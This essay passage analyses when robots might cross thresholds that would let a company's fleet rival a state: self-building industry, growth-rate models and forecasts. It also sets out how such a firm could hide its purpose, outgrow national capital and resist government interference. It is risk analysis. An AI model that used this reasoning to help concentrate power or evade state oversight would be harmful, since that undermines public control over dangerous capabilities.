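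Mass production has not given any company a drone force of its own. Small workshops can make drones from common parts, so production can grow quickly, but one firm would find it hard to keep a lead over a government that can order from hundreds of others. But the government has to place those orders in time. Of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone programme, fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026.

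Some estimates of what civilian industry could add are hard to believe. RUSI repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That is about 60 times world production of all kinds of drones in 2025, and Denain and Rivière doubt that the world could reach a billion even after three years of emergency expansion, partly because propellers would run short.

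## Robots that build robots

Even in the Epoch scenario, people run the robot factories and others make the parts. A company would cross the next threshold if robots could produce robots, their parts and the factories with little or no human labour. Each new robot could then help make more, and output would no longer depend on how many people were willing to work.

No factory in 2026 comes close to building robots without human labour. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) describes a UBTECH plant in Liuzhou, China, that started production on 12 September and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Humanoids there unload, stack and carry goods alongside human staff. Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (2026) reports that they also help with testing and storage. The humanoids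 save some labour at the plant, but people still make the motors, chips and steel it uses.

A better measure would be the hours of human work needed to make each robot across the whole supply chain, including a share of the work of building the factories. If, to use invented numbers, a humanoid took 20 hours of labour to assemble and its parts took 380 hours to make, fully automating assembly would save only 5 per cent of the labour. No robot maker appears to publish such a figure.

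### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe what might follow if robots crossed this threshold. They use "industrial explosion" to mean rapid growth driven by robot factories that build more robot factories, and they expect it to happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. That seems generous, because the first two gains overlap. The best firms do better partly because they have better workers.

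In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect a set of factories to reproduce as a group, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They doubt that any single robot will copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which the number of microscopic machines might double in days, as fruit fly populations can. This stage is much more speculative, and the estimates of yearly doubling don't depend on it.

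Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year for the second stage. One of their two methods compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital they used. If all that value went into new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing workers, and that better management by AI could make the doubling two to four times faster.

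The other method estimates how soon a humanoid could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, at twice the average productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. The robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. Including that expense lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI engineering shortens it to about one.

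Both results depend on rough multipliers. The note also gives inconsistent doubling times, around a year in its main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar payback time, under six months, but points out that owners need not wait for robots to pay for themselves. With returns that high, outside investors would finance more robots, and growth would at first depend on how quickly factories could build them.

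### Binder's input-output calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that speed from government data. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts from an input-output table, which lists what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aircraft, for example, show how much aluminium is needed to make them. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American table covers 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

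The supply of workers normally limits growth. Binder removes that limit by including the robots and computers that would replace workers among the goods the economy produces, so that every input is some industry's output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such a closed system can grow. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the problem as finding the mix of production that allows the largest ρ, where the output of every good must be at least ρ times the amount used as input. A surplus of one good can't make up for a shortage of another.

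In a toy economy, growth depends on how robots divide their work between building robots and building machines. The economy starts with 300 robots and 300 machines, and each robot needs a machine to work. In a year, one robot with one machine can build either three machines or one and a half robots. If all 300 pairs built robots, the economy would gain 450 robots with no machines to use. If half the pairs built robots and half built machines, it would gain 225 robots and 450 machines, so the number of working pairs would rise by 75 per cent. The best split is 200 pairs building robots and 100 building machines, which adds 300 of each and doubles the economy in a year.

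Real industries also use up materials and wear out equipment. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the article, Binder solves an equation of this form:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's annual output. Ax is the output that industries use up as materials, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed for everything to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the only value of g that allows every industry a positive output. With free labour and plants running as they do now, it is 0.61 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.1 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.61).

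The result is much faster than present growth mainly because economies now invest so little in expansion. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no workers. In the fastest-growing mix of output, construction's share rises from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent and machinery's from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent, so a self-building industry would mostly have to build other things.

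The table gives doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Part of output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Coarser data for other rich countries give similar results with free labour, ranging from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data are unreliable. Binder found no reliable figures for China but expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

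### What construction delays change

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery but produces nothing. The loss is small in an economy growing at 2 per cent a year. But if the economy doubles every ten months, productive use elsewhere could have more than quadrupled the resources tied up for two years.

If new robots and machines in the toy economy take an extra year to deliver and install, each year's growth comes from what existed a year earlier. Growth then settles at 62 per cent a year instead of 100, and the economy doubles every 17 months instead of every 12.

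Binder's delays are shorter, averaging one month for equipment and six for buildings, and they add about two months to the doubling time. If the average delay for buildings were two years, the doubling time would rise from about 0.9 to 1.4 years. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that delays slow a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. In that part, Binder redesigns production for cheap robot labour, partly by reviving methods from as far back as 1947 that used more workers and less machinery. The doubling time falls to four to eight months, but this assumes that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits.

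All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and roughly another two to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. "Yearly doubling" therefore applies only after several years of rebuilding.

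### What compounding does

A stock of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would reach 3.2 million in five years (100,000 × 2⁵). It would gain 1.6 million in the fifth year, more than twice the 730,000 replacements a year in the earlier example of a national war. If the stock doubled every two years, it would reach about 570,000 in five years. If it grew by 9 per cent a year, the 2025 rate for industrial robots, it would reach only 154,000.

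Compounding also magnifies a head start. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles yearly, a two-year lead means four times the production. If output doubles every two years, the same lead means only twice the production. The lead also depends on how much each side reinvests. By Binder's figures, if two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years.

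In these calculations, however, the stock of robots keeps doubling only while nearly all of them are building factories, mines and power stations. An owner who pulled them out for another purpose would stop the fleet's growth.

### Whether capable AI could run the robots

Binder assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also control robots. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. On this view, robots lack a competent controller, but their hardware has long been good enough. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through them.

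The HandsOn tests support the point about hardware, since people could complete every task by remote control. But GPT-6 rarely succeeded at the same tasks, although AI was already proving long-open theorems. Its failures show that AI can be extremely good at some cognitive work and still bad at manual work. They don't refute the argument, because Binder assumes a different AI. Davidson and Hadshar also expect manual skill to arrive later, because recordings of physical work are expensive to collect.

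### The last manual tasks

Binder argues that if a few vital tasks resist automation, workers freed from the other tasks could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. More generally, if robots do a share s of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s) before it needs more workers. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then.

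The reply works well for tasks that most people can learn, but badly if only a few thousand specialists can do the last task, such as servicing the most advanced chip-making machines, because laid-off warehouse workers can't quickly learn it. Growing 20-fold takes only 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, growth would reach the limit in less than five years.

Tasks that still need people also matter more to a company seeking independence than to an economy seeking growth. If every production line needed people for one step in 20, a strike by those workers could stop every line.

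### Land, power, permits and imported parts

Minerals look like a weak constraint. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in mining costs would hardly slow growth. The calculation counts buildings and equipment but not land. Land is plentiful overall, though a factory needs a site with roads and a grid connection.

Energy is a more serious limit. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need many solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and at today's costs its doubling time would be closer to two years than one. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that current solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, far longer than any other industry it lists. Better solar technology could shorten this greatly, but Binder concedes that robots, chips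 and vehicles might then limit growth more than energy does.

Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but not stop it, because if one American state banned the robots, another would collect the profits, and if the United States abstained, China might go ahead. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, presents roughly yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. That is believable if regulation means slow permits, which the model can treat as longer construction times, but the model cannot represent a refusal. Although some government would probably agree to host the industry, a company would still need permission from whichever government controlled its sites.

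Another problem is that Binder models an economy that makes everything itself, while every real economy relies on imports. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of output. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chip production could well be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that extra capacity could compensate for long lead times, but acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. This is a real weakness in the model, because its 400 industries are too few to show every specialised part, and a shortage of a part worth 1 per cent of a robot can delay the whole robot.

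Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that arms races or ideological projects could absorb any amount of output. So a company that sells to consumers might slow down once its customers have enough, while a company or government that wants power might keep reinvesting.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left regulation and physical bottlenecks as open questions. Binder has since made considerable progress on the physical bottlenecks and much less on regulation. Grilo (2026), in a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because a maximum growth rate doesn't predict how fast growth will actually be.

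### Whether one company could close the loop

Binder's calculation covers a whole economy, and a company can't simply build a miniature one. A contributor to *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a stripped-down industrial core could grow without human labour. It would make machine tools, wire, sheet metal, electric motors and much else, but few consumer goods. The contributor concedes that this core would be "very very big", though much smaller than all of today's manufacturing.

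The second part of Binder's series has a simple model that seems more encouraging for a company. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they contribute 13 per cent a year, and in about twelve if they contribute 0.1 per cent. For the United States, 0.1 per cent is roughly $30 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could afford. But the model assumes the sector can grow at full speed from the first dollar. Chip factories have a minimum size, so the sector would have to buy from outside until it was large enough to have every kind of plant.

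A company could try to make most things and buy the rest, but then its suppliers would limit its growth. Suppose it starts by buying a tenth of the world's supply of one essential part. After three yearly doublings it needs 80 per cent, and it can't complete a fourth. From then on, its robots can multiply only as fast as the supplier expands, however well they build everything else. Reducers and magnets are already possible bottlenecks of this kind. The supplier's government could also stop the growth by banning exports.

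Davidson considers a company that outgrows the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. If it then acquired $1 trillion of factories and equipment and kept its lead for nine more months, doubling that capital every month would be just enough to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else, since 2⁹ is 512. At one doubling a year, it would take nearly nine years. Davidson called this scenario unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", and later judged it more plausible if AI had first improved itself far beyond human level.

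A company could rival a single state without outgrowing the world economy. American productive capital, including roads and utilities, is worth about $34 trillion, according to Binder's data. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every year would pass that in just over five years if no one else's capital grew. But other firms could buy or copy the same robots, so their capital would grow too. Davidson thinks a company would have some advantage over a country here, since it could coordinate better and refuse sales that helped its rivals.

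It therefore seems more likely that a large economy, or several trading together, would close the loop, and that one company would own an essential part of it. The AI that runs the robots is an obvious candidate. Binder's cheap robots have no onboard computers and take their instructions from data centres. Whoever ran those data centres could control robots in thousands of other firms' factories, though a government could find the data centres and shut them down.

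### Whether it could grow unseen

A company could not hide a self-building industry for long. Binder assumes that each robot draws about a kilowatt, so 3.2 million robots would need 3.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Assembling the 1.6 million robots added in the fifth year would take 160 plants the size of UBTECH's in Liuzhou. The mines, steelworks and building sites supporting those plants would be even larger, and the whole industry would need land, grid connections and shipments that officials already record.

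The purpose would be much easier to hide, because a company seeking profit would build the same factories as one seeking power. In Davidson's scenario, the company grows in the open, lobbying against intervention, fighting competition cases in court and trying to make the government depend on its services. Officials would have strong security reasons to intervene, but they would risk losing jobs, tax revenue and a lead over other countries. With yearly doubling, each year of delay would leave them facing an industry twice as large.

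A company might conceal a pilot plant with 1,000 robots. But if the fleet doubled every year, it would take almost 12 years to reach 3.2 million, and the company could hide its growth for only the first few years.

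## When each threshold might be crossed

A self-building industry cannot start doubling until robots can do most of its work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be. They also rarely forecast the thresholds themselves. Most public forecasts are about household chores, prices or sales, which people can check later, so a forecast date is of little use unless the reader knows exactly which event it refers to.

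Many of the dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines the estimates of volunteer forecasters. Denain and Rivière published robotics questions there in April 2026, alongside their study of production. Some of these questions have fewer than 20 forecasters, so a forecast can move by years when a few people change their minds.

### Household robots

In November 2025, the median forecast of 53 forecasters on Metaculus was that a reliable, general household robot would arrive in August 2032. They saw about one chance in four that it would come by April 2029, and one in four that it would take until June 2038 or later. In December 2025, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, implied a 49 per cent chance by the start of 2030, compared with about 30 per cent implied by the Metaculus forecast.

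Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots attempted, now expects home robots to take at least six years, down from at least 15. That also points to about 2032, but only as the earliest date he considers likely. Rodney Brooks's argument about touch implies a longer wait, because he thinks nobody has yet collected the data robots most need.

The August 2032 figure is a year old, and forecasters have probably become more optimistic since. Metaculus also asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The probability rose from 45 per cent in autumn 2025 to 74 per cent in July 2026, with 112 people forecasting. Price is hardly an obstacle any more, as Unitree's G1 already sells for $13,500. But a robot could meet the question's conditions and still fail at a simple household task one time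 in three.

In early December 2026, 16 forecasters expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house on their own by August 2032. The older median forecast for household chores is the same month, though chores are surely easier than building a house. Either the household forecast would be earlier if it were made now, or the two groups disagree about how fast robots are improving.

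For coercion, the most relevant question on the site may be when a robot on general sale will be able to change a baby's nappy safely and without help. In November 2025 the median forecast was July 2041, nine years after the forecast for the household robot, though only 18 people had answered. Babies wriggle, and a mistake could injure one. Restraining an adult without injury involves the same difficulties, and an adult is much stronger, so the dates forecast for robots that do dishes and laundry are probably too early for robots that can restrain people.

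A larger number of forecasters doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The site's question on when machines will match a kindergartner at building with LEGO had 219 forecasters and a median of March 2027. But in November 2025 its range still began in April 2025, presumably because many forecasters had not revisited their answers for a while.

### Humanoid numbers in 2030

Banks publish the most specific forecasts for mass production. Morgan Stanley expects annual humanoid shipments in China to reach 446,000 by 2030, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 1.2 million a year worldwide, largely because the bank thinks the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid will fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000.

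Both banks expect growth to slow. Output in 2026 has been doubling about every seven months, but Morgan Stanley's figures imply that shipments will double about every 15 months from 2026 to 2030, and Bank of America's imply about every 13. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031 if the trend from 2022 to 2025 continued. They consider this much more speculative than the same calculation for other robots, and the banks are surely right to expect a slowdown. The Epoch scenario, which assumes far more capable robots, falls between the banks' forecasts and this extrapolation.

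Forecasts of household sales are even further apart. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Bank of America's figures add up to only about 2.4 million for all purposes from 2026 to 2030, and the bank expects households to become a large market in the 2040s. The Metaculus forecast would also mean that millions of families buy a domestic robot before the date by which the site predicts a reliable one. People seldom buy unreliable gadgets in such numbers at the price of a used car.

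If either bank's forecast is right, no single company will probably be able to make enough robots for a national war by 2030. The war in the earlier illustration would require 730,000 replacements a year, about 60 per cent of the world total that Bank of America forecasts. A company with a fifth of the world total would make 240,000.

Armies may buy other types of robot in quantity sooner. In early December, Metaculus forecasters saw a 50 per cent chance that some state's armed forces would deploy at least 5,000 robot dogs in an active conflict zone before 2031, up from 40 per cent in June. Five thousand is only about 6 per cent of the quadrupeds built in 2025, so the forecasters' doubt must be about whether robot dogs are useful in war. One objection listed with the question is that they struggle in mud.

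The estimated chance that Russia or Ukraine would deploy a million ground robots in one calendar year before 2031 was 25 per cent, down from the 30 per cent Metaculus gave in August. Ukraine alone used about 15,000 in 2025 and expected to use 30,000 in 2026. If the number doubled every year from there, it would reach 480,000 in 2030. To reach a million, it would have to double about every nine and a half months for four years, and the war would have to last that long.

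### Past forecasts and what happened

An estimate of about 54,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 gives an early check on the banks' forecasts for the year. Bank of America's 90,000 looks about two thirds too high. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China started too low. *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that the bank raised it in June from 28,000 to 50,000, its second increase of the year. The new figure will be very close if it covers everything that Chinese companies make, but the right number is probably nearer 42,000 if it covers only robots bought in China. By June, though, the bank had almost half the year's sales to go on, and Koetsier reports that IDC estimates sales grew by 432 per cent in the first half.

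Forrester's *Predictions 2026* was more sceptical, forecasting that "only a few humanoid robots will get paid to do useful work". About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year, mostly for trials. Because the forecast didn't put a number on "a few", it could be judged either right or wrong.

Robot companies' own targets have been much too early. According to a 2024 comment on Metaculus, Elon Musk announced that Tesla would use its Optimus robot internally by 2025 and mass-produce it for other companies from 2026. Musk has said that Tesla's factories were still making little use of it in January 2026, and he now plans to start public sales at the end of 2027. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected American consumers to have to wait until May 2029 to buy one.

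How many robots Tesla has built is still unclear. Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*, a piece of investor research, puts more than 1,000 in Tesla's own factories, but Tesla has published no count. Sacra also describes teleoperation as crucial to deployments like this one, because remote operators keep the line moving. That would matter for a Metaculus question on whether Tesla will make 1,000 identical autonomous humanoids by the end of 2027, to which forecasters gave 10 per cent in June 2025 and 18 per cent that October. If Sacra is right on both points, Tesla could have the thousand robots already and still fall short on autonomy. (In 2024 one forecaster had put the chance at 99.9 per cent, citing an earnings call, and another had put it at 1 per cent.)

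Figure's plans are just as ambitious. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* cites a plan to deploy 100,000 robots by 2028. Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026) reports that Figure had shipped about 150 in total when investors valued it at $39 billion in 2025. Fanuc, the largest maker of industrial robots, was worth about $36 billion and had more than a million machines installed. Because Figure's valuation rests on future sales, it has strong reasons to name early dates. Foundation has fallen even further behind its plans than Tesla.

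So it is reasonable to discount companies' targets heavily, but some robot forecasts have been too pessimistic. Morgan Stanley underestimated Chinese output, and Holson was surprised when robots solved his tasks within months. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes another underestimate. Its forecasters believe they were right about the product but wrong about investment, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI concludes that a forecast should specify whether it concerns capability, deployment, economics or financing. Brooks also scores his own predictions in public, and his scorecard now includes new predictions about humanoid robots and a section on what he nearly got wrong.

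### Thresholds that few people have forecast

Most available forecasts don't measure when robots will be able to work without remote operators. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) expects autonomous vehicles to provide less than 7 per cent of ride-hailing by 2027. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with regulations city by city. His forecast is about adoption, and a taxi company could eliminate remote assistance altogether and still lack permission to operate in most cities.

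Forecasts of drone deliveries offer indirect evidence about when drones will fly autonomously. Twelve Metaculus forecasters expect about 500 million drone deliveries in the busiest year before 2031. If each flight took ten minutes, an average of about 9,500 drones would be in the air at once, and teleoperation would require as many pilots on duty at all hours. Companies are unlikely to pay for that many pilots, so the forecast implies considerable autonomy. But according to a comment on the question, Amazon alone expects to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade. The forecast may therefore depend on a company target, and such targets have a poor record.

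A forecast about autonomous weapons comes closer to covering both autonomy and jamming, because such weapons could keep working after someone cut their radio link. In August 2025, 17 forecasters on Metaculus gave May 2031 as the median date for a G20 country to field lethal weapons with no human in the loop. They gave a one-in-four chance that this would happen before late April 2029 and a one-in-four chance that it would happen after July 2037. An army might have the technology and choose not to use it, so the date depends partly on politics. The result will also depend on definitions, as the dispute over drones in Ukraine shows.

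Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when a civilian fleet will be able to keep working under jamming, or when one will be able to repair itself. Forecasting questions on these would be hard to write because performance under jamming depends on which jammer the opponent uses, and without published failure counts there is no trend in repairs to extend. Forecasters could instead predict when a fleet will pass specific tests, such as the three-day trial without outside signals or the 30-day trial without technicians.

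Self-charging needs no forecast, because robots can already do it.

### Machines that build machines

There is also little evidence about when a self-building industry might arrive. In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus expected commercially available robots to be able to build a personal computer on their own by August 2030. The standardised parts should help, but several have to fit together to within about a millimetre. This would be a useful sign of progress in assembly, but the robot would start with finished chips, which are far harder to make than a computer is to assemble. The house-building question has the same limitation if somebody else supplies the timber and cement.

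One forecasting question does imply something on the scale of an industrial explosion. Metaculus' *When will the market for industrial robots reach $100 trillion in size?* (2024) had a median forecast of October 2040 in July 2025. That market would be nearly as large as today's world economy, and it is hard to see how it could exist unless robots did most of the work of building robots. But only five people had answered, so the date deserves almost no weight.

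Metaculus forecasters also put an 80 per cent chance on some organisation or state launching a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. Launching such a project is much easier than finishing it, and output at Tesla and Foundation has fallen well behind plan. But if the forecasters are right, money may not be the main constraint on production.

In the *Asterisk* magazine interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about what would limit robots. Cotra considers a world in which AI becomes good enough to operate existing robot bodies, leaving only the number of bodies as a limit. Lee doubts that today's humanoids are anywhere near good enough at handling objects, and expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or more robots. If the world has about 67,000 humanoids at the end of 2026, their number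 would have to double about every 11 months to reach 100 million in ten years, or about every 23 months to do so in 20. Lee's range is therefore less cautious than it sounds, though the 10 to 20 years have not begun if nobody has a good enough prototype.

### The LEAP survey's robots

Expert surveys might seem to avoid the problems of companies' interests and very small groups of forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and in the original report the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent probability.

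The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match when 2030 came, not how likely they thought rapid progress was. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains why the difference matters. To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert sees a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. The expert should then answer about 36 per cent (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). Nobody can tell how many respondents worked this out and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one later admitted misreading the question.

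The institute that runs LEAP corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question's format because researchers can score a forecast of the panel's verdict in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. That is a sensible reason to ask the question, but it doesn't justify treating the answer as a probability of rapid progress. Titotal suggested asking for both a forecast of the verdict and that probability. The error affects one of the 18 questions and doesn't change the report's other findings.

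Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even LEAP's slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, so respondents who expected less had no slower scenario to choose. Bouchard put the chance of the slow scenario's capabilities arriving by then at well under one in a thousand, and noted that Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley, usually an optimist, thought a general-purpose humanoid for chores would take "about another decade".

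The criticism of the survey's design is fair, because a baseline can pull people's answers towards it. But one in a thousand now looks much too low for the household robots. In the slow scenario, they can work more slowly than most people, in a consistent environment and with occasional human guidance. Physical Intelligence's robots have washed a greasy pan, and the Norwegian company 1X rents out a home humanoid for $499 a month. Jonas and the Metaculus forecasters were mostly considering a more reliable and general machine, so their later dates don't contradict the scenario as much as Bouchard suggests.

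### Whether faster AI research would bring the dates forward

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from different views of AI itself. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The definition of general intelligence covers only non-physical work. If a self-building industry needs AI at that level, as Binder assumes, these experts would presumably expect the industry after 2050.

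One result from the same survey suggests that these forecasts are too slow. Panellists forecast the longest software task that any AI model could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so nearly all the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened.

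Progress in software doesn't carry over directly to manual dexterity, as GPT-6's results on the HandsOn tasks showed. It could still help indirectly if AI researchers found ways for robots to learn from fewer demonstrations or designed better simulations. This would bring forward the dexterity and autonomy thresholds most. Reliability would be harder to speed up. To find out which parts wear out after 5,000 hours of use, engineers have to run at least one robot for 5,000 hours, or about seven months without a break, and they may need to repeat the test for a redesigned part. Building factories takes time too. Denain and Rivière expect their timelines to shorten if robots help build robots, but only after the first few waves of production.

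Better AI would therefore probably spread the dates further apart, with robots gaining the skills well before a company had the reliable machines and large fleets it would need.

### How likely several thresholds are by one date

A corporate fleet would probably need several of these abilities at once to rival the state across a whole country. Suppose the first five thresholds must all be crossed, with robots built in ordinary factories rather than by other robots, and each threshold has a 50 per cent chance of being crossed by some date. The chance that all five are crossed by then is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵) if they are independent, and 50 per cent if they are always crossed together.

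The thresholds for dexterity, working without remote help, and mass production seem closely linked. Better robot models would improve dexterity and reduce the need for remote help, and robots that could do most manual work would give manufacturers a reason to build millions. Resistance to jamming and self-repair have weaker links to the rest, because few customers pay for warehouse robots that can withstand military jamming, and software can't stop a gear from wearing out. If each threshold had a 50 per cent chance of being crossed, the first three were crossed together or not at all, and the other two were independent, the chance of crossing all five would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent.

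A second calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose fast and slow general progress are equally likely, and each threshold has an 80 per cent chance of being crossed if progress is fast and a 20 per cent chance if it is slow. Each threshold still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the chance of crossing all five is 0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or about 16 per cent. A range of 10 to 20 per cent therefore seems reasonable. This is several times higher than the 3 per cent for the independent case, but still closer to that case than to the other.

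The individual probabilities are invented, and nobody has published estimates that could replace the ones for jamming and self-repair. The calculation also covers only whether each ability exists somewhere. One company would have to combine all five in the same fleet, which is less likely, particularly if the robots that resist jamming best belong to armies. Even without that requirement, five independent thresholds would each need a probability of about 87 per cent for the chance of all five to reach one half. A fleet with every ability should therefore arrive well after the median date for any one of them.

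The table sets the published dates beside the state of each threshold. Where forecasters have answered only a related question, it gives that question.

| Threshold | State in late 2026 | Published forecasts | Strength of the evidence on dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | 96 per cent success on one factory job; under 2 per cent on simulated tasks without demonstrations | Reliable household robot: median 2032, middle half 2029–2038 | Moderate; several forecasts, but the main one is a year old |
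| Autonomy without remote operators | One remote agent per 43 Waymo cars in normal service; long queues for help in a power cut | State weapons with no human in the loop: median 2031, middle half 2029–2037 | Weak; a related question about armies |
| Operation under jamming | Some drones guide themselves, mostly on single attacks; no public three-day test of a civilian fleet | No direct forecast known | None |
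| Self-charging and self-repair | Self-charging and battery swapping on sale; repair only in laboratory tests that people steered | Charging already crossed; no forecast known for repair | Strong for charging, none for repair |
| Mass production | About 54,000 humanoids a year; drones by the million | Humanoids a year in 2030: 446,000 in China, 1.2 million worldwide | Moderate; banks' forecasts for 2026 missed in both directions |
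| Robots that build robots | Humanoids move goods and help with testing in a factory that people run | Build a personal computer: 2030; a small house: 2032; a $100 trillion robot market: 2040 | Very weak; 5 to 19 forecasters on related questions |

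## Which threshold would most change the balance between firms and states

A threshold that robots cross early may matter little. Self-charging robots are already on sale, and no government has had reason to fear them. One way to compare the thresholds is to imagine a firm whose robots have crossed all but one, and then ask what the state could still do to the firm.

### Taking away one threshold at a time

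In this test, the state functions normally, is mid-sized and has no comparable robots. The firm may use any substitute for the missing ability, such as human mechanics in place of self-repair, so the result depends largely on how easily the state can interfere with the substitute. The first word or two in each cell rates how much the firm's lack of that ability would help the state, a judgement based on the evidence for each threshold.

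| Missing threshold | One site | Capital city | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | A little. Staff on site can handle things for the robots | A lot. Locked doors, barricades and power cuts hold the robots up | A lot. The firm needs loaders, mechanics and factory hands, who can strike |
| Autonomy without remote operators | Somewhat. Police can besiege or prosecute a few hundred operators | Decisive. Thousands of operators must stay loyal and keep their links | Decisive. The firm needs as many operators as a large army has soldiers |
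| Operation under jamming | A little. A wired network still works | Decisive. The government can jam the whole district at once | A lot. The firm loses wherever the army gathers its jammers |
| Self-charging and self-repair | A little. Technicians are already there | A little. Few robots break down in three days, and a small crew can change batteries | Somewhat. Technicians can refuse, but new robots can replace broken ones |
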